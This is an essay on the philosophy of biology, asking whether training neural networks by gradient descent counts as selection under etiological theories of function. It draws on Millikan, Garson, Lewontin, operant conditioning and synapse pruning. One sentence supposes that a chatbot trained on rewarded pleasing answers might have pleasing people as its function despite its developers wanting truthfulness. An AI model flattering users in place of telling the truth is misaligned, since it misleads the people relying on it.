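# Does training by gradient descent count as selection in etiological theories of function?

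## Functions, selection and how a network is trained

A theory of function is an account of what it takes for a thing to be *for* something. The heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but biologists hold that hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. Most philosophers who have tried to explain what makes this true look to the past. Pumping blood helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts today. The noise played no such part. An *etiological* theory determines a thing's function by the causal history that explains why the thing is there. On the best-known version, the selected-effects theory, that history has to be one of selection, and a thing's function is the effect that selection favoured.

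Artificial neural networks are an awkward case for these theories. A network learns to recognise a face or continue a sentence through training, rather than by following instructions written by hand. The training usually uses gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Trained networks have parts that do identifiable jobs, and researchers often describe a part as being for a particular job. Whether such a description can be literally true on a selected-effects theory depends on whether gradient descent is a kind of selection. This is hard to settle because selection normally means choosing among many things, while gradient descent changes a single network.

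### What a theory of function must deliver

When biologists name a trait's function, they are often explaining why the trait exists. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses the example of zebra stripes, which on the leading hypothesis deter biting flies. Stripes must exist before they can deter flies, so the explanation refers to the effect of stripes on earlier zebras. On this hypothesis, striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones because their stripes deterred flies, and today's zebras inherited the pattern through this process of selection. Garson claims only that such an explanation gives part of the reason why a trait has a frequency above zero. It need not explain why every animal has the trait. For example, about 1% of male ruffs, a species of wading bird, mimic females, and their unusual features have functions even though nearly all other males lack them.

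A theory also has to distinguish functions from lucky effects. In *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) discusses an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Heat makes fruit flies develop faster and become smaller adults. Large flies do better in dry air because small ones dry out. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are also humid, so flies grow larger in the cooler, drier places, where large size helps. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same response to heat makes flies small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that this response has the function of matching size to surroundings, even in the Middle Eastern population. It follows inevitably from the fly's metabolism and would occur whether or not it helped.

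A theory of function also has to account for malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump, which is why it counts as diseased. Ruth Millikan calls what a thing is supposed to do, and can fail to do, its *proper function*. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) argues that accounts based on a thing's present abilities deal badly with things that lack the ability in question. Accounts based on history handle these cases better because they determine a thing's function by its past, so a heart can have the function of pumping even when its present condition prevents it from doing so.

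In the main rival account, from Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. Millikan's example is the water cycle, in which clouds function as makers of rain although they are not for anything. Neither Millikan nor Godfrey-Smith rejects Cummins's notion, but they think it explains how a system works rather than why a part is there. The distinction matters for neural networks because a researcher can show that a part contributes to what the network does without showing anything about the part's proper function.

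### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Modern etiological theories descend from Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions". Wright held that the function of X is Z when two things are true:

- (a) X is there because it does Z;
- (b) Z results from X's being there.

Pumping satisfies both clauses, since hearts are there because they pump, and pumping results from there being hearts. The thumping noise satisfies (b) but not (a). The formula mentions no goals or designer, and it depends almost entirely on clause (a). Godfrey-Smith attributes its simplicity to a less demanding idea of explanation. Earlier writers such as Carl Hempel thought that a function could explain the heart only if one could infer from it, with certainty or high probability, that there would be hearts, which no one can do. Wright required an explanation only to cite a factor that made some of the alternatives less likely.

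The formula turned out to be too broad. In *Wright on Functions*, Boorse (1976) imagined a scientist whose laser draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and the scientist notices it but breathes in the gas and passes out before fixing it. The leak is there because it lets out gas, since otherwise the scientist would have closed it, and the escape of gas results from the leak. Both clauses hold, so the formula makes letting out gas the leak's function, which it plainly isn't. Godfrey-Smith gives a variant with no person in it. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and the current would carry the small rock away if it were not doing so.

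In both stories, a single thing has an effect that happens to keep it in place. The leak does not descend from earlier leaks, and it did not win out over other leaks that released less gas. Later authors concluded that the "because" in clause (a) must involve selection. On organizational theories, however, a part can get a function by helping a complex system in a way that also keeps the part itself going, even if it has no ancestors or rivals. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that such theories attribute functions too liberally and that attempts to tighten them fail. The hose is relevant to neural networks because a network is also a single thing, and training leaves some of its parts in place because of what they do.

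### How much copying Millikan and Neander require

Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* deals with the hose by limiting direct proper functions to members of a *reproductively established family*, which is roughly a set of things linked by copying. One thing is a copy of another in this sense if they share some character and, had the original been different in that respect, the copy would have differed to match. Two cars off the same production line are copies of a prototype but not of each other. A member of the family has F as its proper function if its ancestors did F and their doing F helps explain why the copying continued, and hence why this member exists. Having the character must also have correlated with doing F across a set of items that includes some without the character.

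The copying can be indirect. Hearts, for example, are built by genes that get copied, rather than copied from other hearts, and Millikan's definition covers families of things produced this way. The copying also doesn't have to be genetic. Millikan (2014), in *The Language-Thought Partnership*, recalls having once called proper functions "biological functions", which misled readers into thinking that they all came from the selection of genes. The definition also covers learned behaviours, customs, words and tools. Even new things with no ancestors can have *derived* proper functions if the device that made them has the function of making such things.

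Karen Neander's definition, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), is narrower. It identifies a trait's proper function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In full, the function of a part of an organism is whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. A neural network has no genotype, so its parts cannot have functions under this definition. But little follows from this, because Neander was defining functions in physiology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* makes clear. The same entry lists philosophers who let functions arise from learning, conditioning and the spread of ideas.

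Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that requiring copying seems to exclude functions acquired through learning. Fred Dretske had proposed that an inner state of an animal can acquire a function during the animal's lifetime, when learning recruits the state to cause some movement because the state indicates something about the surroundings. This fits Wright's formula very well, since the state has its role because of what it indicates. However, it is hard to see the state as the latest in a line of copies. Dropping the copying requirement would remove this problem, but the theory would then need another way to exclude the leaking hose. Garson's generalized selected-effects theory (GSE) tries to provide one. On this theory, lasting longer than rivals in a population can take the place of copying.

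Whether a function requires rival traits is a separate question from whether it requires copying. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, found that the standard definitions, which philosophers had treated as equivalent, contained two different theories. On the strong theory, a trait has a function only if selection favoured it over alternatives. The weak theory requires only that the trait is hereditary and that it contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors, and so to its own reproduction. Suppose that a trait helps to produce sperm and eggs, and that by chance no mutation ever produced an alternative to it. The trait then has a function on the weak theory but not on the strong one, because it was never selected over anything else. Buller prefers the weak theory, partly because biochemical traits seem to vary so little that selection may never have acted on many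 of them.

### Lewontin's three conditions

If selection is the source of functions, a definition of selection should not take animals and genes for granted. The one that most people cite is from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, which reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- *Variation*: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- *Differential fitness*: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
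- *Heritability*: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population will evolve as long as these conditions hold. Lewontin stressed how general they are. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. They apply to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as to organisms. In one set of experiments that Lewontin describes, strands of RNA copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and the mutant strands that copied fastest took over the mixture. The conditions do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

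Later work adjusted the details. For example, Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no further advantage. Variation does not have to be random either. Evolution by natural selection can work on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, although selection then explains less of the result. This supports counting gradient descent as selection, because the changes it makes are far from random.

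Godfrey-Smith also considers a population in which nobody reproduces. It has two types, A and B, and the proportion of A rises because B individuals fight off disease less well and die faster. Lewontin's 1970 wording can count this as a difference in fitness, since it includes survival, but his 1980 wording excludes it because it covers only numbers of offspring. Godfrey-Smith mostly sides with the exclusion. He regards culling as part of evolution by natural selection but not enough by itself. Garson and the older theorists disagree about whether culling is enough for a *function*, so the two processes need separate names. *Differential reproduction* means that some variants are copied more often than others because of what they do. *Differential retention* means that some variants last longer because of what they do, whether or not anything copies them.

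### Gradient descent

An artificial neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, into output numbers, which might stand for "cat" or for the next word of a sentence. It is made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule and passes the answer on to further units. The connections between units usually stay fixed during training, so what the network does with a given input depends on its weights. A large language model has many billions of weights.

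Training typically starts from random weights, and the network's first outputs are useless. A formula then compares the outputs with the right answers in a set of training examples and gives a single number, the *loss*, which is high when the network does badly. The next step is calculus. For every weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little and the others stayed put. The full list of these slopes is the *gradient*. All the weights then move a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

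new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards greater loss.

The smallest possible network has one weight, and its output is the input times that weight. Suppose the weight is 2, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The output is 4, which is 2 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is also 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −8, so the loss falls as the weight rises. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 2 − 0.05 × (−8), or 2.4. The output is now 4.8 and the loss is 1.44. Another step brings the weight to 2.64, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero.

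Real training repeats this step many times, usually with a small batch of examples each time, and changes all the weights together. Two features of the example carry over to real training. The computer found the slope with the weight at 2, without needing to run the network at 2.4 or 1.6 to see which was better. The new value of 2.4 then replaced the old one.

### One network and no rivals

At first sight, Lewontin's conditions do not apply to gradient descent, because there is no population. A dog breeder with a hundred dogs might let only the best five have puppies. An engineer who trains a network by gradient descent has a single network and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, so there are no competitors for it to outlive or outbreed.

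Yet training looks much like the kind of history that etiological theories were meant to capture. The weights have their present values because of how weights like them affected the loss. If a network contains a group of weights that responds to curved lines, this may well be because responding to curves helped it label pictures correctly. That explanation fits Wright's clause (a) almost word for word, but the leaking hose also satisfied clause (a), so satisfying it is not enough to show that the weights have a function.

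The revisions that philosophers made after Boorse do not obviously help. Buller's weak theory doesn't require rivals but still requires heredity, while Garson's theory doesn't require copying but still requires a population. A single network trained by gradient descent seems to have neither copies nor rivals, at least when considered as a whole. Perhaps they exist at another level, among the network's parts or in the sequence of its states.

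Whether training confers proper functions affects whether part of a network can make a mistake. Suppose that a part becomes active when a picture contains a cat, and occasionally when it contains a small fox. If the part is *for* detecting cats, it makes a mistake with the fox. If we can say only what activates it, then it detects cats-or-small-foxes and has made no mistake. Philosophers first met this problem in theories of thought, and many answered that a mental state represents whatever it has the function of representing, so that error is a failure of function. If training confers proper functions, the same answer is available for networks, and "this part is for detecting X" can be true in the same way as "the heart is for pumping blood". If it does not, the sentence describes either causes and effects inside the network, as in Cummins's account, or what somebody wanted.

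The same goes for whole systems. "This system is supposed to do Y" might mean that its developers want it to do Y. On an etiological reading, it means that the system's history favoured doing Y. A chatbot whose training rewarded pleasing answers might have pleasing people as its function, even if its developers wanted it to tell the truth. Garson insists that functions in this sense do not depend on anyone's present interests or values, so developers could not change one just by disapproving of it.

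Inspecting a finished network would not settle whether its parts have functions either. Millikan accepts that if an exact double of you came together by cosmic accident, its heart would have no function, because it would have the wrong history. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan replies that such a heart would be like fool's gold, with the usual marks of purpose but no purpose. By the same reasoning, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained network, the parts of the resulting network would have no proper functions, though it would behave identically to the trained one.

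### Five questions to ask of any process

The definitions above disagree about what selection requires, so checking gradient descent against each requirement in turn is more useful than giving a plain yes or no. The requirements apply equally well to a pigeon, a brain cell or a language model.

1. *What varies?* It could be the whole network, a single weight, or a *pathway*, meaning a group of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. The variants must also face the same test. Buller's illustration is two people lifting identical chairs, one of which is bolted to the floor. The outcome tells us about the floor and nothing about who is stronger.

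2. *What is copied or kept?* For Millikan and Neander an item's direct function depends on copying. For Garson it can be enough that one item lasts longer than another.

3. *Are the variants really tried?* Millikan's definition refers to things that ancestors actually did. A bridge design that an engineer rejects on paper never carried any traffic, and its failure was only a calculation.

4. *Do they compete?* Lewontin's well-fed bacteria show that variants can do better or worse without fighting over anything. Garson asks for more, namely a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing.

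5. *Does the effect explain why the trait is there?* Variants can reproduce at different rates without the difference between them being the cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes. Even where a trait did cause success, only some of its effects may have mattered. Buller gives the example of polar bears, whose warm coats are also heavy. Every bear that benefited from the warmth carried the weight too, so the numbers of survivors alone cannot tell the two apart. To say that the coat is for warmth, one has to know how it helped the bears to survive.

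## A pigeon learns to peck a button: trial-and-error learning as selection

A pigeon is in a box with a button that releases food when pecked. At first it does many things, such as scratching the floor, and gets food only when it happens to hit the button. Gradually it pecks the button more and does the other things less. Psychologists call this *operant conditioning* and call a consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent a *reinforcer*. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most closely associated with these experiments, recorded the pecks on a moving paper tape with a pen that shifted a small step at each peck, so a steeper line meant faster pecking.

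People understandably compare this with natural selection, because the pigeon's behaviours vary, they have different consequences in the box, and those that bring food become more common. The pigeon actually tries the variants, and they compete, at least in the sense that a bird scratching the floor isn't pecking the button. An experimenter can also check which effect explains the pecking. Skinner's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* points out that a peck has natural consequences besides food, since the bird feels and hears the key. Disconnecting the food would show whether these are mere side effects, like the thumping of the heart. It is harder to say whether one peck is in any sense a copy of another.

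### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Skinner's 1981 article "Selection by Consequences" treats evolution, individual learning and culture as instances of a single kind of causation, found only in living things and in machines that living things make. In a new preface to *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he argued that natural selection prepares an animal only for a future that resembles the past, and that operant conditioning partly makes up for this by letting consequences select new behaviour while the animal is still alive.

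Philosophers who explain thought in terms of function also used the idea that learning is a kind of selection. If all functions came from the selection of genes, it would be hard to see how anyone could think about protons or traffic lights, which made no difference to our ancestors' survival. Millikan's main answer is that beliefs have derived functions, which they get from the evolved mechanisms that produce them. But she also suggested in her 1984 book that behaviours can undergo a kind of differential reproduction during learning and so acquire functions directly. David Papineau went further, arguing in several works from 1984 onwards that learning processes are selection processes. If he is right, a learned belief can have its own function, which is the effect for which learning favoured it.

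Papineau's example is a child learning to say "blue". Adults respond warmly when the child points at something blue and says roughly the right word, so the tendency to say "blue" becomes fixed and the tendency to say "red" disappears. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, finds this unconvincing. Infants can tell colours apart at four months, long before anyone could reward them for it, so the lesson can only be about what the word means. Children also don't need this sort of feedback to learn words, as long as people talk to them.

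### What counts as a copy

One bad example does not refute the general idea. To assess it, Kingsbury uses a definition of selection from *A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn, 2001), which was meant to cover biology, immunology and behaviour. The paper defines selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, arranged so that the interaction makes some variants replicate more than others.

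Kingsbury adopts this definition with one change, which is to allow rougher copies than the word "replication" suggests. She keeps the requirement of copying because she thinks it separates selection from sorting, as when waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach. She then proposes three conditions that B must meet to be a copy or descendant of A:

1. A and B share some properties.
2. A causes B to exist.
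3. Had A lacked certain of the shared properties, B would have lacked them too.

The three conditions are necessary for something to be a copy, so they can rule things out, but they are not sufficient. The food you ate last week gave you the energy to get this week's food, and the two may satisfy all three conditions, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's.

Kingsbury thinks operant conditioning may well qualify as selection. The pigeon's behaviours are what multiply, and the food dispenser makes pecks multiply faster than scratches. But most human learning doesn't look like this, so she turns to a more demanding case.

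### The gardener's hypotheses

Suppose that a gardener spends five years finding out how to grow good tomatoes. She acts on five hypotheses along the way:

- P: variety A will thrive in the soil as it is.
- Q: variety B will thrive in the soil as it is.
- P1: A will thrive in more acid soil.
- P2: A will thrive in less acid soil.
- P3: A will thrive in more acid soil with added nutrients.

She begins by planting both varieties in untreated soil. B does less well, so she abandons Q. A does better but not well enough, so she modifies P into two new hypotheses, P1 and P2, and tries them in different parts of the garden. The plants in less acid soil get worse, so she abandons P2. The plants in more acid soil improve, so she modifies P1 into P3. After P3 has held up over several trials, she believes it.

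The result looks like a family tree in which the unsuccessful branches die out. But the successful hypothesis, P3, doesn't reproduce. A hypothesis reproduces by giving rise to modified versions of itself, and the gardener has no reason to modify P3. It survives, but it has no more offspring than P2. This is a problem even if P3 could count as a product of selection whatever happens to it afterwards. P3 became a belief only after surviving the kind of tests that earlier hypotheses had failed, and that part of the process involves survival without reproduction.

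Kingsbury also points out that she had to arrange the example carefully. A sensible gardener might well think that B's poor performance in untreated soil doesn't indicate how it would do in treated soil. Q would then have had descendants too, and the process would look much less like selection.

Perhaps the things that reproduce are not hypotheses but plantings. Each spring the gardener plants variety A in treated soil again, long after the rival methods have gone. Or perhaps they are the occasions on which she calls the hypothesis to mind. Both suggestions face the same worry. The 2006 planting does not seem to cause the 2007 planting. Instead, the gardener's standing belief about tomatoes causes both. Two red blood cells from the same bone marrow also have a common cause, and the later cell is not a descendant of the earlier one. Kingsbury notes that the worry applies equally to the pigeon,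 unless nothing inside the bird causes its pecks.

She replies that hearts have the same problem. No heart directly causes another, yet any usable notion of descent has to include them. She concludes that trial-and-error learning *may* sometimes be selection, pending a better account of descent.

The comparison with hearts slightly overstates how closely these cases resemble selection, because cells copy the genes that connect a mother's heart to her child's, whereas the gardener's belief stays in her head from one spring to the next. But the comparison with blood cells understates the resemblance. If one red cell had been misshapen, the next would have been no different, whereas the success of the 2006 planting is part of the reason the gardener still holds her belief in 2007. And if scratching had brought the pigeon food, it would now be scratching. Later behaviour therefore depends on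 what earlier behaviour was like, which is much of what the third condition requires. However, it depends on the whole run of earlier pecks, and once there have been many, no single peck makes much difference.

### Beliefs that never had rivals

Even if trial and error is selection, people acquire many of their beliefs in other ways. Kingsbury's example is reading in a book that Paris is the capital of France. The reader discards some details, such as the typeface and the sentence's position on the page, but these are not rival beliefs. Often the reader never entertained the thought that London is the capital of France, so the true belief was not selected over an alternative. There is often no immediate benefit either. Kingsbury allows that people may get some satisfaction from acquiring beliefs, but this would not mean that there were alternatives to select from.

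She concludes that some learning is selection but much of it is not, so Papineau cannot rely on selection to explain how learned beliefs in general get their functions. She also rejects the reply that learning selects *concepts* and beliefs inherit functions from the concepts that make them up. If a blade, a cog and a handle from other devices came together by accident and happened to open cans, each part would still have its own function, but the assembled device would not be *for* opening cans. If this is right, showing that the parts of a neural network have functions would not be enough to show that the whole network has one.

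### A breeding population of behaviours

Kingsbury's challenge to anyone who calls learning selection is to specify what reproduces. The psychologist J. J McDowell's *evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics* does this quite literally. It is a computer model, which Riley (2022), in *Approximating McDowell's Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks*, describes in detail. An artificial animal contains 100 potential behaviours. Each is a string of ten binary digits, and so also a number from 0 to 1023. The model then repeats five steps:

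1. The animal performs one of the 100 behaviours, chosen at random.
2. If this earns a reward, behaviours with nearby numbers become more likely to be parents. If it doesn't, all 100 are equally likely.
3. Each pair of parents has one offspring, which takes each digit at random from one parent or the other.
4. Each offspring has (usually) a 10% chance of a mutation, which flips one digit.
5. The 100 offspring replace the old population.

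Some ranges of numbers stand for useful actions. For example, 471 to 511 might stand for pecking the left key and 512 to 552 for pecking the right one. The other numbers stand for grooming, exploring and so on.

The model's behaviour is a lot like that of real animals. When two keys each provide food at unpredictable times, pigeons divide their pecks roughly in proportion to the food they have received from each. The usual formula is:

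B₁/B₂ = b × (R₁/R₂)ᵃ

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards received. The constant b measures any fixed preference for one key, and a measures sensitivity to the rewards. If pecks were exactly proportional to rewards, a and b would both equal 1. In most studies of live animals a is about 0.8, and the model gives about 0.83.

The model does not establish that pigeons have breeding populations of behaviours in their heads. Riley considers it biologically implausible and tried to obtain the same results from two artificial neural networks. In the simpler one, each middle unit connects to ten output units by weights of either +1 or −1, so its weights represent a string of ten digits. Two middle units fire at a time and determine each output digit on which their weights agree. The other digits are set at random. This gives the same range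 of results as mating two parents with those strings. After a reward, each weight that disagrees with the rewarded output has a fixed chance of flipping to match it. Rewards change the existing weights, and nothing in the network is born or dies.

Riley compared both networks with twelve findings about McDowell's model, nine of which have counterparts in experiments on live animals. The simpler network reproduced ten of the twelve, and the other network, whose weights could take any value, reproduced seven. Both failed on the two findings about how sensitive behaviour is to the rate and size of rewards, because their sensitivity changed far more with the mutation rate than the model's did. Some of the successes were only approximate. For example, the simpler network switched between keys two or three times as often as McDowell's model.

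The main cause of the discrepancy was *genetic drift*, meaning changes in a population that come from luck in who reproduces. Each generation in McDowell's model is a random sample from the possible offspring of the last, so a behaviour that becomes common by chance tends to stay common for a while. To show this, Riley gave each system one reward followed by 25 steps without any, and repeated the test 10,000 times. McDowell's model tended to repeat its last behaviour, even if that had earned nothing, while the simpler network did not. Riley then gave the simpler network a small reward after every behaviour, regardless of its result, and readjusted the strength of the ordinary rewards. This brought the network close to McDowell's model when Riley repeated two of the three sets of experiments.

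So the model is lifelike partly because of chance rather than selection, since drift makes some behaviours more common regardless of their effects. More importantly for Kingsbury's challenge, a network can behave much like a breeding population without copying anything. The comparison is not entirely independent evidence, because Riley tuned the extra reward to improve the match. But it suggests that an animal's behaviour could fit an evolutionary model very well without any copying inside the animal.

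### Doing without copies

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, agree with Kingsbury that copies are hard to find in learning, but deny that this matters. They think it is arbitrary to restrict functions to things that reproduce, and rely instead on Garson's generalized theory, on which outlasting rivals can be enough to give something a function.

They apply this to the connections between brain cells. Suppose that a rat meets red things, which are edible, and blue things, which are not. One cell responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third cell that makes the rat try to eat. Only trying to eat the red things brings food, so the first connection survives and the second disappears. The surviving connection then has the function of causing feeding, because causing feeding is what led it to survive when its rival didn't. In real brains,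 the chemical dopamine may help select connections. An unexpected reward makes certain cells release it, and one plausible hypothesis is that it strengthens only the connections that took part in the rewarded behaviour.

Garson and Papineau attribute the view that learning fits the model of differential reproduction to Artiga, whose *Learning and Selection Processes* (2010) concerns the learning of new skills. Connections might reproduce if, for instance, a successful one brought its cell the nourishment it needs to grow more. Garson and Papineau reply that a woman's first child might make her so happy that she decides to have another, but this would not make the second child a copy of the first. There is also no reason to expect the later connections to resemble the successful one more than they resemble the failed one.

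Garson and Papineau's account still excludes some kinds of learning. If a dog regularly hears a bell before it gets food, its brain connects the two because the relevant cells are active at the same time. This happens whether or not the connection helps the dog. Since no effect of the connection explains why it formed, they give it only a derived function. In operant conditioning, by contrast, the results of a behaviour feed back to the connections that produced it.

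Garson and Papineau use addiction to argue that derived functions are not enough for operant conditioning, even though evolution built the learning mechanism. Drugs such as cocaine release dopamine directly, so they reinforce drug-seeking without providing the biological rewards that the mechanism evolved to track. Garson and Papineau find it natural to say that the addict's behaviour has the function of obtaining the drug. If it does, this function cannot derive from the purpose of the evolved mechanism, and selection within a lifetime must be able to create functions by itself. Someone who does not share the intuition could say that the behaviour has no function and is a malfunction of the reward system. The case also does not settle the dispute about copying, because a defender of copying could treat each episode of drug-seeking as a descendant of earlier ones.

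Garson and Papineau's account solves the puzzle about the gardener's winning hypothesis. P3 has no offspring, but they accept persistence in place of reproduction, and the gardener kept P3 while dropping others because acting on it produced good tomatoes. However, Garson and Papineau also require a population whose members affect one another's chances. P and Q clearly competed, since the gardener dropped Q for doing worse than P. It is less clear that P2 competed with P1, because she dropped P2 after the plants in less acid soil did badly, and she would presumably have done so whatever happened to P1. She needs only one method and has limited ground, so every success may leave less room for the alternatives, but that competition would come from the limits of her garden rather than from trial and error in general.

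It also matters that she did the planting. Garson and Papineau, restating Kingsbury's point, describe someone who considers two hypotheses and accepts one after some reflection. If reflection alone decides between them, neither hypothesis has produced any tomatoes, so producing tomatoes can't be why the accepted one survived.

The account still does not cover the belief about Paris. Garson and Papineau's change lets things acquire functions by lasting, but only if they outlast something else, and the reader of the book had no other candidate in mind. Garson and Papineau do not claim that every mental function comes from selection within a lifetime, so they could presumably treat this belief's function as derived.

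## Synapses kept or pruned, and rocks on a shore: selection without copying

A synapse is the junction where a nerve cell passes signals to another cell. Young animals grow more synapses than they keep. In a newborn rat, for example, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but all but one withdraw within two weeks. Similar losses happen in the developing brain, and activity partly determines which connections survive.

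Synapses last or disappear, but they do not reproduce, so under a theory that requires copying, a synapse cannot get a function directly from having outlasted other synapses. Garson thinks it can, and synapse selection is the main example behind the generalized selected-effects theory (GSE).

### The covered eye

In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for the first few months of life, then recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex. In normal cats, about 80% of these cells respond to either eye. In the deprived kittens, the vast majority responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and they still did not respond to the other eye even after the deprivation ended.

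The covered eye's connections disappear because the open eye's connections are active. Disuse alone does not explain the loss, since kittens that spent their first months in complete darkness kept about as many two-eyed cells as normal kittens. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, calls the process a zero-sum game, in which one synapse disappears because another stays.

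It is less clear what the synapses are competing for. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, describes one hypothesis, on which the receiving cell makes a limited supply of a chemical that synapses need to survive. Normally the visual cortex develops separate bands of cells for the two eyes. When experimenters added more of the chemical, the bands did not form, which makes sense if there was enough for all the synapses. When they took the chemical away, connections from both eyes decayed. On another hypothesis, the incoming cells harm one another directly, with no shared supply. This difference matters under Garson's later definition of a population.

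### Why copying might not matter

Garson defines a trait's function as whatever activity contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Anything that had a function on the older theory keeps it.

Philosophers accepted the selected-effects theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. Garson argues that retention does all of this equally well. If so, the demand for copying looks arbitrary. For example, a cell in a kitten's cortex has connections only from the open eye because those connections carried visual information. Any heat they gave off was a side effect, because it played no part in their survival. If disease later stops one of them from carrying signals, that connection is failing to do what it was there to do.

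This argument does not depend on pruning being much like evolution, and Garson takes no position on whether pruning is a form of natural selection. The question for gradient descent is therefore whether it provides the same three things, not whether it resembles dog breeding. However, the leaking hose also has an effect that explains why the leak is still there. Only the words "within a population" exclude it from the definition, and those words have caused most of the problems with the definition.

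Millikan can attribute functions to synapses without changing her theory. The brain's pruning machinery evolved because it adapts animals to their surroundings, so the connections it leaves have derived functions. Garson accepts that derived functions exist but objects that their source is often unclear. For example, one brain region responds especially to letter strings that follow the spelling rules of the reader's language. Writing is too recent for this region to have evolved for reading. Its function might derive from a mechanism for recognising shapes, one for communication or one for tracking correlations of any kind, and it isn't obvious how a researcher would choose between them.

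Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan and denies that retention explains as much as copying. Copying can take a trait from rare to common. Without reproduction, a trait can make up a larger share of the population only if things without it disappear, which shrinks the population. A thing that lasts also keeps nearly all its properties. Its survival explains why it is still here, but not why it has one trait rather than another.

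We can still identify a function despite this last point. Under Garson's definition, a synapse's function depends on which activity caused it to survive, and experiments like the one with the darkened kittens can help identify that activity even though the synapse's other properties survived too. But Roloff seems right that retention explains less. Pruning can explain why a useful synapse is still there, but not how a synapse with those properties arose.

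Harriet Fagerberg raises a different objection, that GSE can give a single trait conflicting functions. Antibodies evolved to attack foreign particles. But the body also multiplies some antibodies and not others during a person's lifetime, and this process could favour antibodies that attack healthy tissue. On GSE, attacking that tissue would be both the function of these antibodies and a failure to do what antibodies evolved to do. Garson replies that this consequence is interesting but not a problem for the theory, since nobody would reject a theory of belief for allowing people to hold contradictory beliefs.

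Garson also replies that the traditional theory allows conflicts, since natural selection can act on individuals and groups at once. In insects called water striders, selection among individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection among groups works against it. This isn't an ideal example, because selection against a behaviour does not give it a contrary function. Millikan gives a better one. "Pass the salt" has the direct function of getting people to pass the salt, but a sarcastic speaker can give it a contrary derived function. So GSE is not the only theory that allows conflicts. Still, Millikan can say which function is derived, whereas on GSE the antibodies have two conflicting direct functions.

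### Selection against construction

Neuroscientists have also argued about whether selection shapes the brain. In 1976, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin argued that it does. In their view, the brain repeatedly produces a surplus of more or less random connections, and activity determines which remain. Changeux later summarised learning as stabilising some existing combinations of synapses and eliminating the surplus.

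Gerald Edelman came to a similar view from immunology. Some immunologists had thought a foreign particle moulds an all-purpose antibody into the right shape, which would be a kind of *instruction*. Edelman supported the rival theory that the body makes a huge variety of antibodies in advance and multiplies those that fit. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) draws the same contrast for the brain. The brain's fine wiring differs greatly between individuals, which would be a serious defect in a computer but is the kind of variation selection requires. Edelman thought selection acts mainly on groups of hundreds or thousands of closely connected cells. Experience strengthens some populations of synapses and weakens others, which Edelman calls "differential amplification" to distinguish it from the differential reproduction in evolution.

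Others, including Dale Purves, Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, thought that the brain mostly builds what it needs. On this view, known as *neural construction*, activity makes connections grow and strengthen where they are likely to be useful, so there is much less to prune. A classic example is Hebb's rule, from 1949. If one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them changes so that the first cell can do so more easily in future, without anything having to get weaker.

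This is the closest precedent for denying that gradient descent is selection. A gradient step also changes connections in a direction likely to help, instead of producing random variants and discarding the failures. If directed growth in a brain is construction, it is natural to say the same of directed changes to a network's weights.

Purves and others pointed out that the number of synapses in the human brain rises between birth and puberty, which would be strange if development were one burst of growth followed by a long period of pruning. Changeux and others replied that growth and pruning alternate many times, so the total can rise even if selection occurs in every round. Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker later found both growth and pruning at once in kittens. About a week after they deprived one eye of sight, the nerve fibres carrying its signals were shorter and had fewer branches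 than those for the open eye. The open eye's fibres were also longer and more branched than in a normal kitten.

Garson concludes that both processes exist and that nobody knows which is more common. The evidence is best for synapses. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among whole groups of cells and points out that even Edelman supports the idea with evidence about synapses.

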